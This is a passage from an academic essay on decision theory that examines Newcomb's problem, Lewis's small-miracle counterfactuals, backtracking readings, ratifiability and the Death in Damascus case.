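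Adam Elga argued, using the example of cooking an egg, that exact match with the actual future can take a much smaller miracle than this. Pruss describes a similar case with a dropped egg. If we ran the process backwards, heat and sound would converge on the broken pieces and lift them back into a whole egg. This requires such precise coordination that moving one piece of shell a quarter of an inch would stop the egg from reassembling. Elga's example relies on the same fragility. Suppose we start with the actual world some minutes after someone cracks an egg into a hot pan, make one tiny lawless change, and follow the laws backwards from there. The egg never gets back into its shell, so we reach a world where nobody cracked it. After the change, that world matches ours exactly for ever. It therefore has one small miracle and an enormous region of exact match, just like the worlds that Lewis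 favoured, but its past is quite different from ours.

We could do the same with Newcomb's problem by starting a few minutes after the agent has taken both boxes, making a tiny change and working backwards. The result may be a world where she never took both boxes and there was no predictor. So Lewis's priorities may not keep Monday's prediction fixed when the antecedent is "if I had not taken both boxes".

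But she almost certainly didn't take one box in this world, because a disturbed process running backwards would hardly ever produce a person reaching for an opaque box. Pruss accepts Elga's counterexample but points out that its antecedent is that an event doesn't happen, whereas taking one box is an event. Two-boxers can therefore avoid the difficulty by describing each option as an act rather than as the absence of one.

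Pruss's wider complaint is that we tend to ask about antecedents that an earlier local event could have brought about. He thinks Lewis's asymmetry between past and future reflects this habit and so gives no independent basis for time's arrow. This complaint matters less for decision theory, because choices are antecedents of this kind, which a few neurons can bring about.

### How long may the transition last?

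Since the miracle comes before the act, the supposed world differs from ours for a while before she takes the box. Lewis thought we need a transition like this. If a match stays a foot from the striking surface until the moment we suppose someone strikes it, it would have to cross that distance instantly. Likewise, if the agent is already reaching for both boxes, she needs a moment to draw back one hand.

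Lewis did not say how long a transition may last. Beebee (2003), in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*, shows that its length depends on both how long a world matches ours and how large a miracle it contains. Suppose Beebee in fact stays at her desk, and we ask what would be the case if she arrived at the pub in ten minutes' time. In one world she stays at her desk until the last tenth of a second, then vanishes and reappears in the pub doorway. In another, she suddenly wants a beer after five minutes and walks there. The first world matches ours for longer but contains a much larger miracle, so the second is arguably nearer. Transitions can last much longer than five minutes. In Pruss's example, if Al Gore had been president in November 2001, he would presumably have been president since Inauguration Day in January.

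In principle, then, the transition could begin before Monday, depending on what we suppose. "If I took one box" requires only a decision and a movement. But "if I were a convinced one-boxer" requires a set of settled opinions, and it might take a large miracle to produce them all at noon on Tuesday. A small miracle years ago, when she first read about the problem, could have led to them by the ordinary laws of nature, and the predictor would then have found a one-boxer on Monday. So "if I were a convinced one-boxer, I would be rich" may be true by Lewis's priorities, even though "if I took one box, I would be rich" is false.

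One of Pruss's cases suggests that a supposition about a single act could also push the miracle back before Monday. In this case, Nixon pressed the button, but a thousand independent Soviet devices cut the cable. It seems obvious that if none of the devices had activated, there would have been a holocaust. But stopping a thousand devices takes a widespread miracle. If Nixon's decision depended on a single neuron, a small miracle there would have stopped him from pressing the button, and none of the devices would have activated. Lewis's first priority selects that world, so the counterfactual comes out false.

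Suppose the two-boxer distrusts herself and has installed a thousand independent devices, each of which will make her take the clear box if she tries to leave it. Disabling them all on Tuesday would take a widespread miracle. But if a single neuron originally made her a two-boxer, a small miracle in that neuron would be enough for her never to have installed the devices and to take only the opaque box. The predictor would foresee this and fill the opaque box. So in the nearest world where she takes one box, she gets the million, and U recommends one-boxing, although nothing she does on Tuesday affects what is in the box.

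The best answer is probably that she cannot take one box while the devices are working, so one-boxing is not one of her options and CDT need not assess it. An ordinary agent could leave the clear box on the table, and a small event in the brain just before noon would be enough for that to happen.

### A change of mind on the way

Even a short transition may leave time for a change of mind. In Beebee's pub example, the miracle gives her a new desire that makes going to the pub sensible. If the two-boxer's miracle worked the same way, then just before noon she might come to find the $1,000 repulsive, or start to believe that her choice affects the opaque box. It could then be rational for her to take one box. "If I took one box" would have become a revised antecedent, although it mentions only an act.

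Lewis's priorities usually count against a miracle that gives the agent a new desire. The desire has to produce a decision before it produces an act, so history would depart from ours slightly earlier than if the miracle affected the decision directly, and Lewis's priorities favor the later of two equally small miracles. The pub case gives a reason to suppose a new desire, since something has to get her out of her chair and keep her walking for five minutes, whereas picking up a box takes only a second or so.

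But the miracles may not be equally small. If the agent is very firm in her views, it might take many neurons firing together to make her decide against them, and only a few to give her a new desire. Lewis's distinction between large and small violations is too rough to settle cases like this. He also thought that the transition to an act might go in various ways. He hoped so because, if the present act determined exactly how the moments before it would have gone, it would be hard to explain why this was not backward causation. If the agent changes her mind in some of the nearest worlds and not in others, then neither "if I took one box, I would be acting irrationally" nor "if I took one box, I would be acting rationally" is true.

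The sums of money are the same either way. These worlds all depart from ours after Monday, so the opaque box is empty in all of them, and taking it alone still costs her $1,000. A change of mind matters more when the agent cares about his own state of mind, as the man who is afraid of heights does. If the miracle that sends him to the cliff edge works by removing his fear, this counts as a benefit of going under a careless version of CDT. Defenders of CDT could insist that the transition leaves the agent's grounds unchanged, or they could say that only effects of an act count as its results. The second answer seems more convincing, since in these worlds he loses his fear before he goes to the edge.

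In *Transition Periods and Miracles*, Đorđević and Ostojić would drop transitions altogether. They argue that transitions and small miracles lead Lewis into error, and that by his own method worlds without a transition are at least as near. If actual history continues right up to the antecedent and then changes abruptly, the agent has no time to change her mind first. The drawback is that the match has to cross a foot in an instant. This problem is smallest when the antecedent is about a decision, such as "if I decided to take one box", because nothing has to move across the room and the decision can occur exactly when the two histories diverge.

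### Whose choice is it?

If the supposed world first diverges from the actual world at the decision, then the decision is itself the miracle. Gallow describes a different choice, on Lewis's view, as "a miraculous, inexplicable event". One might object that such an event is no more the agent's choice than a muscle spasm would be. CDT would then be comparing something she does with something that merely happens to her. And since spasms are neither rational nor irrational, it would be wrong to say that one-boxing is still irrational in the supposed world.

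In the literature on free will, Beebee sets out a related argument that if the past and the laws guarantee that someone will not do a thing, she is unable to do it, because doing it would require a miracle and nobody can perform miracles. If this is right, one-boxing is not an option for a two-boxer in a deterministic world. Lewis replied that being able to do something that would require a miracle does not imply being able to perform one. The miracle would happen shortly before the act, and the act would then follow lawfully.

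Beebee thinks Lewis is not entitled to this distinction. She imagines bidding for a house at an auction. Another bidder has gone above her limit, and she has a moment to decide whether to raise her hand. She decides not to. In the nearest world where she raises it, her decision to do so may itself be the miracle. Lewis could not reply that every act that didn't actually happen needs an earlier miracle to start it, because by the same reasoning that miracle would need an earlier one, and so on without end. Beebee concludes that Lewis cannot rule out agents who can break the laws of nature, although she thinks the idea of a law rules them out.

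*Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* defends Lewis by arguing that acting freely in a deterministic world does not require the ability to perform miracles. But it concedes that he cannot rule out this ability, and it recommends a broadly conditional account of abilities instead. On a simple version of that account, the two-boxer is able to take one box provided that she would take it if she chose to.

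Beebee's argument is a bigger problem for Lewis's view of free will than for the timeline, because CDT requires that the agent be able to take one box, but not that she be unable to perform miracles. Still, her argument means that we cannot answer the spasm objection just by saying that the miracle happens before the choice.

A better answer is that the miracle leaves most of the agent's mind unchanged. She still wants $1 million and knows that nearly everyone who takes one box gets it. She thinks this is a bad reason to take one box, and the miracle only has to make her act on it anyway. She then forms an intention, carries it out, and could tell us what she is doing. Afterwards she may well reproach herself. This is much like having another drink while believing that one shouldn't, which we usually still count as a choice. A spasm involves no intention, so we can exclude it by making the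 antecedent "if I chose to take one box".

The choice may still be hers even if the event is a miracle. The same neurons might fire lawfully in a world with different laws, or with some small probability in our world if its laws are indeterministic. Whether a choice is hers presumably depends on how it is connected to her mind in the world where she makes it, not on whether that world obeys our laws.

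This answer is limited because the more closely a choice must reflect the agent's reasons to count as hers, the more the miracle has to change those reasons. If her reasons must support the choice on balance, she has to change her mind before she can take one box, and taking it will then be rational. Lewis's treatment of an irrational choice therefore works only if a choice can be more than a spasm without the agent's reasons supporting it on balance. People make such choices all the time. An agent who could not act against her reasons would never make one, so to suppose that she took one box, we would have to change either her reasons or the sort of agent she is.

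## Supposing that the agent stays rational

We can imagine circumstances that would give an agent good reasons for an act, instead of imagining that she acts against her reasons. People often do this without noticing. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, someone is standing at a tenth-floor window with only pavement below. It seems true that if she had jumped, she would have died. But she doesn't want to die, so it may also seem true that if she had jumped, it would have been because there was a safety net.

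### The net and the quarrel

As things are, she wants to live and can see that there is no net, so jumping would be irrational. If there were a net, she would still want to live, but she would see the net, and jumping might be rational if she would enjoy the fall. "If I had jumped" is therefore a revised antecedent if we also suppose that there was a net, and a plain one otherwise.

She might reach the net by reasoning as follows.

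1. I would jump only if it were rational.
2. It would be rational only if there were a net.
3. So if I jumped, there would be a net.

The first premise is true if it means "if jumping were irrational, she wouldn't jump." But the argument needs it to mean "if she jumped, jumping would be rational," and this doesn't follow. On both Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, "if not C, then not A" can be true when "if A, then C" is false. The nearest world where she jumps may be one where she jumps for no good reason. We can conclude that there would be a net only if we decide that keeping her rational matters more than keeping the pavement empty.

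Gallow explains the two claims about the window by what each speaker holds fixed. Someone who says she would die holds fixed the lack of a net and works out the effects of the jump, while someone who says there would be a net holds fixed her wish to live and works out what must have come before the jump. Gallow thinks both claims can be true, but notes that Jackson thought the claim about the net was false as a counterfactual. Jackson thought people who accept it have confused it with a conditional about how things actually are, "if she jumped, there was a net". A friend who trusts her good sense can reasonably say that conditional on hearing that she has jumped.

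The story of Jim and Jack, which Lewis adapted from P. B. Downing, has an extra step. The backtracker reasons that if Jim, who is proud, asked Jack for help, there would have been no quarrel yesterday, which would make it sensible for Jim to ask, and so Jack would help him. The one-boxer also reasons back and then forward, from taking one box to a favourable prediction, and from that prediction to the million.

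It would be foolish for Jim to ask for help because of this reasoning, and much more foolish for the woman to jump, but one-boxers can accept both judgments. Jim remembers the quarrel, so asking for help would give him no evidence that it never happened, and the woman can see the pavement. EDT therefore recommends the same actions as CDT in both cases. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent cannot see into the opaque box, and her choice is excellent evidence of what is in it. The two cases show that backtracking can be a bad guide to action, but not that it is one in Newcomb's problem.

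Another difference is that without the quarrel it would be rational for Jim to ask, whereas a different prediction would not make one-boxing rational by CDT's standard, since two-boxing is better whatever the predictor did. For a causal decision theorist to take one box and stay rational, we have to suppose that she has different reasons, perhaps because the clear box is empty. The predictor would then presumably expect her to take one box and put the million in the opaque box. So we might backtrack either to keep the agent rational or to keep the predictor right. One-boxers need only keep the predictor right, although some of them argue for this from the premise that the agent is rational.

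### Horgan's case for backtracking

Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that Newcomb's problem calls for a backtracking reading of counterfactuals. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho 2025) follows the argument through Horgan's later essays. The argument starts from Lewis's (1979) view that which possible worlds count as near depends on the context. On Horgan's reading, a world's nearness depends more on whether the predictor is right than on how much of the world's history matches ours. So in the nearest world where a two-boxer takes one box, the predictor expected this and she gets the million. Horgan recommended acting as if the choice could cause the prediction, though he did not think that it does.

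To explain why this reading suits the problem, Horgan introduced "act-independent knowledge", meaning knowledge that does not rest on evidence about which option the agent will choose. If the predictor is infallible, the agent has act-independent knowledge that she will act as he predicted. She can therefore ignore the two outcomes in which he is wrong, where she would get $1,001,000 or nothing. The same idea seems to give the right result for the woman at the window. She knows that there is no net because she has looked, and this knowledge does not rest on evidence about whether she will jump, so she should keep that fact fixed when she imagines jumping.

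Horgan also gave each side an argument about what the agent has the power to do when the predictor is infallible. The two-boxer says that if the million is there, she has the power to get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one, and if it isn't, she has the power to get $1,000 or nothing, so taking both is better either way. The one-boxer says that she has no power to make the prediction false, so she can get only $1,000 by taking both boxes, but can get $1,000,000 by taking one.

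These arguments do not seem to get us much further. To say that the agent has the power to get $1,001,000 is roughly to say that she would get it if she took both boxes. The two sides disagree about that counterfactual, so they will also disagree about her powers.

thiagovscoelho objects that nobody could have the knowledge Horgan describes. To know that I will act as predicted, I must infer it from what the prediction was and what I will do, and the second of these is not act-independent. This seems too quick. I can know that a calculator will give the right answer to a sum before I know either the sum or the answer, because I know how reliable calculators are. thiagovscoelho allows that the knowledge might instead rest on a mechanism linking prediction and act, but argues that such a mechanism either bypasses deliberation, so that there is no decision to make, or leaves the outcome of deliberation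 open, so that the agent cannot know the prediction is right. But a process can depend on deliberation and still be predictable. My friends may know which film I will choose after I have thought about it.

But even if she has this knowledge, it is about what she will do, not what would have happened if she had done something else. Horgan therefore needs another reason to hold the predictor's accuracy fixed rather than the contents of the box. His later work makes the case without counterfactuals and concludes only that the agent may rationally disregard the outcomes in which the predictor is wrong. He finds he cannot show that she must. He ends by calling the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which two genuine principles of rationality conflict.

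### Coherence and the golf swing

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to supply a reason from the nature of rational choice. They assume that the predictor's success is no accident. If he had just been lucky so far, they too would take both boxes. So when he examines the player, there must be signs of a process that will lead to her choice. For the choice to be rational, it must also fit with her beliefs, desires and other mental states, and her reasoning must be part of that process. Her psychological make-up is then a common cause of her choice and of what is in the box. They conclude that if a one-boxer who won the million had taken both boxes, her make-up would have been different, the predictor would have noticed, and she would have got only $1,000.

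They compare this to a golf swing. Golfers learn to follow through after hitting the ball, even though nothing they do then can affect its flight, because a golfer who isn't going to follow through swings differently from the start. Viger and colleagues imagine a golfer with an injured shoulder who reasons that once she has hit the ball, the shot will be good or bad whatever she does, so she can spare her shoulder by stopping. This reasoning will lead her to hit bad shots repeatedly.

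This analogy works well for plans. A golfer who plans to stop her swing early spoils her shot, and a player who plans to take both boxes will probably find the opaque one empty. But if a golfer intends to follow through, hits the ball cleanly, and then stops because a dog runs in front of her, the ball goes just as far. Lewis's late miracle is more like this interruption than like a plan to stop, because it happens after the predictor has set up the boxes.

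Viger and colleagues object that such a miracle would turn a committed one-boxer into a two-boxer at the last instant, so her decision would conflict with her own psychological history and be irrational. Causal decision theorists can agree that she would be acting out of character, but by their standard she would have switched to the rational option. Coherence alone also does not seem to favour one box. In Viger and colleagues' own story, a philosophy student takes both boxes because she believes that she cannot change what is in them, and this choice fits her beliefs and desires. They can reply that she is mistaken about whether the contents depend on her choice, but then their argument rests on that dependence and not on coherence.

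They also present Lewis with a dilemma, which they credit to Horgan. If the miracle does not affect the predictor, his prediction will be wrong, contrary to his stipulated success. If it does, his prediction will change with her choice, as they claim. But on Lewis's ranking, keeping the past the same matters more than avoiding an extra mistake, even if the predictor's success is lawlike, as Viger and colleagues assume. The dilemma is a problem only for someone who already ranks the predictor's accuracy above keeping the past the same, as Horgan did.

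Supposing that the player stays rational is harder when she can look inside the opaque box before choosing, as in a variant that Gibbard and Harper introduced. If she sees the million and says that the box would have been empty had she taken both, she sounds like the woman who looks down at the pavement and says that there would be a net. Viger and colleagues answer that this is a different problem, because a player can now react to what she sees. One who always did the opposite of what the predictor expected would make him wrong every time, which contradicts his 99% success rate. They add that if such players are rare, the best strategy is still to leave the $1,000, since this makes it most likely the million will be there. That may be good advice before the predictor examines her, but it doesn't follow that she would lose a million she can already see by taking another $1,000.

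### Moving the miracle earlier

We can make the predictor foresee the supposed choice by moving the miracle earlier and having it change the agent's disposition. Suppose again that she is in fact a convinced two-boxer, that the predictor examines her on Monday, and that she chooses at noon on Tuesday. For simplicity, suppose he correctly identifies whatever disposition she has on Monday.

| When the miracle happens | What it changes | What the predictor expects | What she gets by taking one box |
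|---|---|---|---|
| Just before noon on Tuesday | Her decision | Two boxes | Nothing |
| Monday night, after the prediction | Her disposition | Two boxes | Nothing |
| Sunday | Her disposition | One box | $1,000,000 |

The Monday-night miracle shows that a change in her disposition gets her the million only if it comes early enough for the predictor to detect it. If we calculate U using Sunday miracles, and the predictor is right about 99% of agents with each disposition, we get the same figures as EDT, and one-boxing wins easily. The timing matters only if the predictor has examined the person who chooses. Viger and colleagues describe a friend who takes over at the last minute from a player who falls ill, and they agree that the friend should take both boxes. A miracle that made the friend a one-boxer on Sunday would not affect a prediction about the original player.

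A miracle on Sunday may or may not make it rational for her to take only the opaque box. It might convince her that her choice affects the contents, in which case taking one box would be rational by CDT's standard. Or it might make her someone who resolves to take one box and always keeps her resolutions, but leave her desires and her beliefs about the boxes unchanged. Taking one box would then still be irrational by that standard. The predictor would fill the opaque box in either case, because he responds to what she will do, not to whether it is rational.

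If we allow earlier miracles, we have to say how early they may be. thiagovscoelho discusses a well-known example in which smoking does not cause lung disease, but an inborn predisposition causes both the disease and a taste for smoking. A miracle last week that removed a smoker's taste for cigarettes would leave her predisposition and her risk of disease unchanged. A miracle before birth could remove both the taste and the predisposition. It would then be true that if she didn't smoke, she would be less likely to fall ill, but this would be a strange reason for her to give up smoking.

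Viger and colleagues could reply that the state the predictor examined is part of her decision, but an inborn predisposition is not. They regard a decision as an extended process that begins no later than the interview. But they also apply their argument to predictions from the remote past, when hardly any of the causes of her choice involved her thinking. So they can't require the common cause to be part of her deliberation.

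If we suppose an earlier miracle, we also seem to be asking a different question. On Sunday, she may be able to decide what sort of agent to become, and causal decision theorists can agree that she would do better to become a one-boxer. On Tuesday, she can only decide what to do with the boxes. Viger and colleagues discuss a player who convinces herself that she will take one box, but at the last moment reasons that the million must be there and takes both. They say the predictor will usually have foreseen this, so the box will be empty. They are right that her plan is bad, but if the box is already empty, she would not have got the million by sticking to one box.

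### What a deliberating agent should hold fixed

Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a deliberating agent should not backtrack when she supposes an act. Someone at the edge of a cliff, for example, should not suppose that if she jumped, she would have a parachute. The agent should also keep her basic desires constant while she considers each option. If she prefers vanilla to chocolate, she should not imagine that she would prefer chocolate if she chose it. She should even pretend that her will produces the act independently of those desires.

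The ice-cream case shows why an agent needs some rule like this. Suppose vanilla is worth 10 to her and chocolate 6. If she assumes that she would choose chocolate only if she preferred it, she may value chocolate at 10 as well, and then she has no reason to choose vanilla. The same thing could happen in any decision, leaving her with no reason to choose one option over another. The parachute case raises a more practical worry. Jumping does not produce a parachute, so an agent who includes one in her calculation is relying on a parachute she doesn't have.

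The pretence that her will is independent of her desires is false, and the predictor is reliable because her choice comes from her psychology. But she can adopt the pretence without forgetting what she knows about herself. If she expects to take both boxes, she can still conclude that the million is probably missing. The pretence only stops her from using different probabilities of the million when she evaluates one-boxing and two-boxing.

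But holding her desires fixed does not settle Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor relies on a feature of her brain that reliably indicates what she will do but has no effect on what she wants or believes. We could then keep all her desires and beliefs fixed and still let the feature and the prediction vary with her choice. Weirich's ban on backtracking rules this out, but the argument from ice cream does not. If the prediction varies with the option, the agent still has something to choose between, because one-boxing is worth far more than two-boxing.

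So causal decision theorists need another reason to hold the prediction fixed. Weirich's reason is that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, not evidence of one. One-boxers will say that this assumes what they deny.

### Which reading should decision theory use?

*On the Plurality of Counterfactuals* (Holguín and Teitel 2024) gives reasons to doubt that the correct meaning of counterfactuals could settle the matter. Holguín and Teitel think that "I would have died" and "there would have been a net" can each be true in the right context. They also doubt that there is a sharp line between backtracking and the standard reading. Someone in New York might say, "If we were at Wimbledon right now, we would be enjoying the tennis." We naturally imagine that she planned the trip and travelled in the usual way, not that she has just materialised in the stands. In that case, she must have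 had different priorities, perhaps weeks ago. So even an ordinary counterfactual can require changes in the agent's past desires, and backtracking may differ only in requiring bigger ones.

Decisions do seem to limit which readings we can use. Holguín and Teitel imagine that the person at the window would love to jump into a net. In some contexts she can truly say that if she jumped, there would be a net. Yet there seems to be no context in which she can truly say "I should jump". If the backtracking reading were suitable for decisions, such a context would be easy to find. This is a good reason not to suppose that there would be a net when evaluating whether she should jump. But she also shouldn't jump according to EDT, so the example does not show which reading to use when the agent cannot see what is in the box.

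Decisions also don't pick out a single non-backtracking reading. Holguín and Teitel borrow from Dorr the case of Frank, who has devoted his career to defending a deterministic law and cares above all that it is true. If we hold the whole past fixed, any act he does not perform would have required a breach of the law. So if he expects to spend all his money on lottery tickets, he seems to have a strong reason to do it. Holguín and Teitel add the case of Lavinia, who cares above all that history went exactly as it did. If we hold the laws fixed instead, any act she does not perform would have required a different past, so she has the same strange reason to do whatever she expects to do. They suggest that we may sometimes hold the laws fixed and sometimes the past, or that ordinary counterfactuals are only an approximate guide to what we should do.

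If that is right, causal decision theorists should not rely on English to support them. *Two-boxing is irrational* also questions whether English requires the reading they need, since we can often understand claims about the past in a backtracking way. Causal decision theorists can still specify the reading they mean, as long as they defend it on other grounds. John Martin Fischer suggested that a two-boxer can even accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still argue from dominance, but Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argued that this does not work. According to Viger and colleagues, Fischer replied that the actual past constrains our free choices. On this view, an agent's options are ways of continuing history as it actually went, so a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty could not have got the million, even if it is true in some sense that she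 would have been rich if she had taken one box.

One-boxers can also accept their opponents' counterfactuals. Michael Dummett, whom Viger and colleagues quote, thought that someone who has taken one box and won may be entitled to say that he would have got more by taking both. But Dummett considered this only a remark about how we use counterfactuals, and thought that before choosing, the agent would be a fool to ignore the high probability that if he takes both boxes, he will get only the smaller sum. That last conditional is about how things actually are, and Jackson thought people were confusing this kind of conditional with a counterfactual when they talked about the net. Jackson's diagnosis does not help against Dummett, who knows which conditional he is using and thinks it is the right one for making decisions.

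## Options whose status changes when they are chosen

An agent who decides to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem learns that the opaque box is probably empty, but this gives her no reason to change her mind. In some other problems, deciding on an option gives the agent evidence that she would do better with a different one. The option may then stop being rational because she has chosen it.

### An appointment with Death

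Gibbard and Harper took the standard example from an old story. A man in Damascus knows that he has an appointment with Death at midnight. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and he will survive only if Death is in the other city. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be, and Death is good at such predictions.

Suppose survival is worth 10 to the man and dying is worth 0, and that Death is right 90% of the time wherever the man goes. Let x be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Death will be in Aleppo if the man goes there and Death was right, or if the man stays and Death was wrong:

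P(Death is in Aleppo) = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

The probability that Death is in Damascus is therefore 0.9 − 0.8x. Since the man has no influence over where Death is, CDT uses these same probabilities to assess both options. He survives in Aleppo if Death is in Damascus, and the other way round, so:

U(Aleppo) = 10(0.9 − 0.8x)

U(Damascus) = 10(0.1 + 0.8x)

| x | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | CDT recommends |
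|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | Aleppo |
| 0.25 | 7 | 3 | Aleppo |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.75 | 3 | 7 | Damascus |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | Damascus |

If he thinks he will probably stay, CDT recommends Aleppo. Once x, his probability of going, rises past 0.5, CDT recommends Damascus. His desires, his options and Death's accuracy stay the same. Only his opinion about what he will do changes, but that opinion is one of his grounds because it affects where he thinks Death is. EDT does not have this problem, since V is 1 for both cities.

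He might stop deliberating at x = 0.5, where neither city looks better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce think rational deliberation sometimes ends like this, with probabilities for the options instead of a decision. But the man has to be somewhere at midnight, and once he knows he is going to Aleppo, he will wish he were staying. Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the rationality of going, but Joyce disagrees.

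Tossing a coin would help the man if Death could not predict how it would land. If the coin came up for Aleppo, he would learn nothing from this about where Death was, so he could go without regret and with an even chance of survival. But if Death can predict coin tosses too, the man is no better off.

### Ratifiability

An option is ratifiable if it is best given that the agent chooses it. U(B given A) is the value of U for option B under the credences the agent would have on learning that she will take A. Option A is ratifiable if and only if U(A given A) is at least as high as U(B given A) for every option B. Going to Aleppo is not ratifiable, because U(Aleppo given Aleppo) is 1 and U(Damascus given Aleppo) is 9. Staying in Damascus is not ratifiable either, for the same reason. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more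 whatever the agent has learned about her choice.

Richard Jeffrey, who introduced ratifiability, applied it to decisions. A decision is ratifiable if it selects the act that looks best once the agent has finally decided on it. Paul Weirich and William Harper applied ratifiability to the options themselves. The difference matters when an agent may fail to do what she decides to do. For example, driving through a flooded stretch of road may be the quickest way home, but someone who decides to do so may get stuck halfway.

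Spencer and Wells reject the rule that a rational agent takes a ratifiable option whenever she has one. They use an example from Brian Skyrms in which a reliable predictor has put money under three shells.

| | Predictor expected J | Predictor expected K | Predictor expected L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Choose K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Choose L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only J is ratifiable, because choosing K is evidence that L holds a dollar more, and choosing L is evidence that K does. But suppose the agent is sure she won't choose J and is evenly divided between K and L. K and L then each have a U of $9.50 and J has a U of about nothing, so it would be silly to choose J to avoid regretting a dollar.

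Ratifiability can also come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Gallow and David Barnett for choices between two options. It scores option A by U(A given A) − U(B given A), scores B the same way, and favors the option with the higher score. For the man in Damascus, both scores are −8. If the journey to Aleppo lowers his utility by 1, the score for Aleppo falls to −9 and the score for Damascus rises to −7, so he should stay. This seems sensible, since he is equally likely to meet Death either way and staying spares him the journey.

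### "Would be irrational" and "is irrational"

The man might express his predicament in either of two ways:

1. If I chose Aleppo, going there would be irrational.
2. Given that I choose Aleppo, going there is irrational.

Ratifiability concerns the second sentence. When we add "I choose Aleppo" to what the man believes and recalculate U, Damascus is better, so the second sentence is true by CDT's standard. The first sentence is a counterfactual, so on Lewis's account its truth depends on the nearest world where he chooses Aleppo.

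Suppose he in fact decides at eight o'clock to stay in Damascus. Just before eight, he was already 90% sure that he would stay, and Death had correctly predicted that he would. In the nearest world where he chooses Aleppo, history is the same until a small miracle occurs in his brain shortly before eight.

| | Actual world | Nearest world where he chooses Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| x just before he decides | 0.1 | 0.1 |
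| Option with the higher U | Aleppo, by 8.2 to 1.8 | Aleppo, by 8.2 to 1.8 |
| His decision | Damascus | Aleppo |
| x just after he decides | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| Option with the higher U | Aleppo | Damascus |
| At midnight | He dies | He survives |

The late miracle does not change his earlier credences. If we judge his choice by those credences, choosing Aleppo is rational in the supposed world, and the first sentence is false. If we judge it by what he believes once he has decided, the first sentence is true, and he has reason to turn back while he still can. So "if I chose Aleppo" is a revised antecedent only if we judge his choice by his later beliefs.

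This assumes that he decides first and learns what he has decided afterwards. But deciding to go may partly consist in becoming sure that he will go. In that case, he never chooses Aleppo while still expecting to stay, and the first sentence may be true even with a late miracle. An earlier miracle could also make it true. If he had been planning the journey all week, he would have expected to go, and by his own credences Damascus would have been the better choice.

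If we assume a late miracle and keep his earlier credences, it would always have been rational to choose the city he did not expect to choose. For example, if he had been 90% sure of going to Aleppo, it would have been rational to choose Damascus. This may be true, but it helps him little, because if it leads him to expect to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks better again.

### Should it matter whether one does it?

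Many people find it odd that an option's status could depend on whether anyone takes it. Moral philosophers have discussed a principle that rules this out, the Principle of Normative Invariance. Howard-Snyder (2008), in *Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don't!*, formulates it as the claim that an action's moral status does not depend on whether someone performs it. Gustafsson (2019), in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, credits Erik Carlson with a stronger version, on which the status of an available act does not depend on which available act the agent performs.

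The principle is attractive because we deliberate to find out what we ought to do and then do it. If the answer depends on what we will do, we seem to need the result of our deliberation before we can begin. The principle also counts against some moral theories. Suppose a theory holds that only people who actually exist at some time matter. Having a child who would suffer terribly might then be wrong if one had the child, but not if one didn't, since there would then be nobody to wrong. Many people would see this as a reason to reject the theory.

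Howard-Snyder nevertheless rejects the principle. She rebuts arguments for it, offers five counterexamples, and concludes that changing it to avoid them would leave it neither interesting nor powerful. Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, argues that it is not paradoxical in itself for an act's status to depend on whether someone performs it, although it seems to be.

A variant of the story shows why Bykvist may be right. Suppose Death likes the man and tries to wait in the city where the man will not be. Choosing either city is then evidence that it is safe. Which city is rational may still depend on which he chooses, but he can comfortably pick either. The original story is disturbing because whichever city he picks, he seems to have picked the wrong one.

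Gustafsson's Principle of Satisfiability describes this worry better. It requires that in any choice between finitely many acts, at least one would not be wrong if the agent performed it. Gustafsson thinks violations of invariance need not be very worrying as long as this principle holds, because an agent may still be able to comply with morality. But he argues that objective act consequentialism violates the principle. On that view, an act is right if and only if no alternative would have a better outcome.

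In his example, you are about to become an investment banker. You are selfish and will do little good with your money, so it would be better to become a voluntary worker. But in the nearest world where you volunteer, you are less selfish. From there, the nearest world where you become a banker is one where you are still unselfish and give a great deal away, rather than the actual world. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 if you are a selfish banker, 2 if you are a volunteer and 3 if you are an unselfish banker. Then banking is wrong because volunteering would be better, but if you volunteered, that would be wrong because banking would be better.

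Gustafsson points out that the example fails if small miracles are allowed in measuring how close worlds are. If a volunteering world matches ours until a tiny event changes your choice, you are still selfish in it, and the nearest banking world to it is the actual one. He rejects this measure of closeness because you would then be volunteering against your own judgement, with beliefs and desires that support banking.

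He does not discuss Death in Damascus, but the same reasoning applies. If the miracle is late and we judge the man's options by his credences just before he decides, Aleppo is rational when x is below 0.5 and would still be rational if he chose it. Both invariance and satisfiability hold. Gustafsson's objection is also weaker here, because the miracle makes the man do what his beliefs and desires already support. The drawback is that we must ignore what the man learns by deciding. If we count it, whichever city he chose would be irrational, and satisfiability fails.

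### The committed two-boxer

An agent's decision to take both boxes passes the test of ratifiability, but Noonan argues in *Two-boxing is irrational* that she cannot justify it at all. He calls an agent committed to an act if she has not yet done it but believes she will because she has decided to. His argument about a committed two-boxer runs roughly as follows.

1. She cannot deny that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box, because all the evidence points to a million.
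2. So the aim of getting more than nothing does not justify taking both boxes instead of one.
3. The aim of getting more than she would get by taking one box does not justify it either, at least not by itself.
4. She has no other justification.
5. If a committed agent cannot justify her choice, it is not rational for her to carry it out.

The third step rests on a principle about aims. Noonan accepts that we sometimes have aims we can describe only with a counterfactual. But he thinks such an aim justifies an act only if, together with our beliefs, it gives us another aim that we can describe without a counterfactual. Suppose I want to make more from a deal than my rival would have made in my place, and I believe he would have made $1 million. This gives me the aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. It doesn't help me choose between making $2 million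 honestly and $3 million dishonestly.
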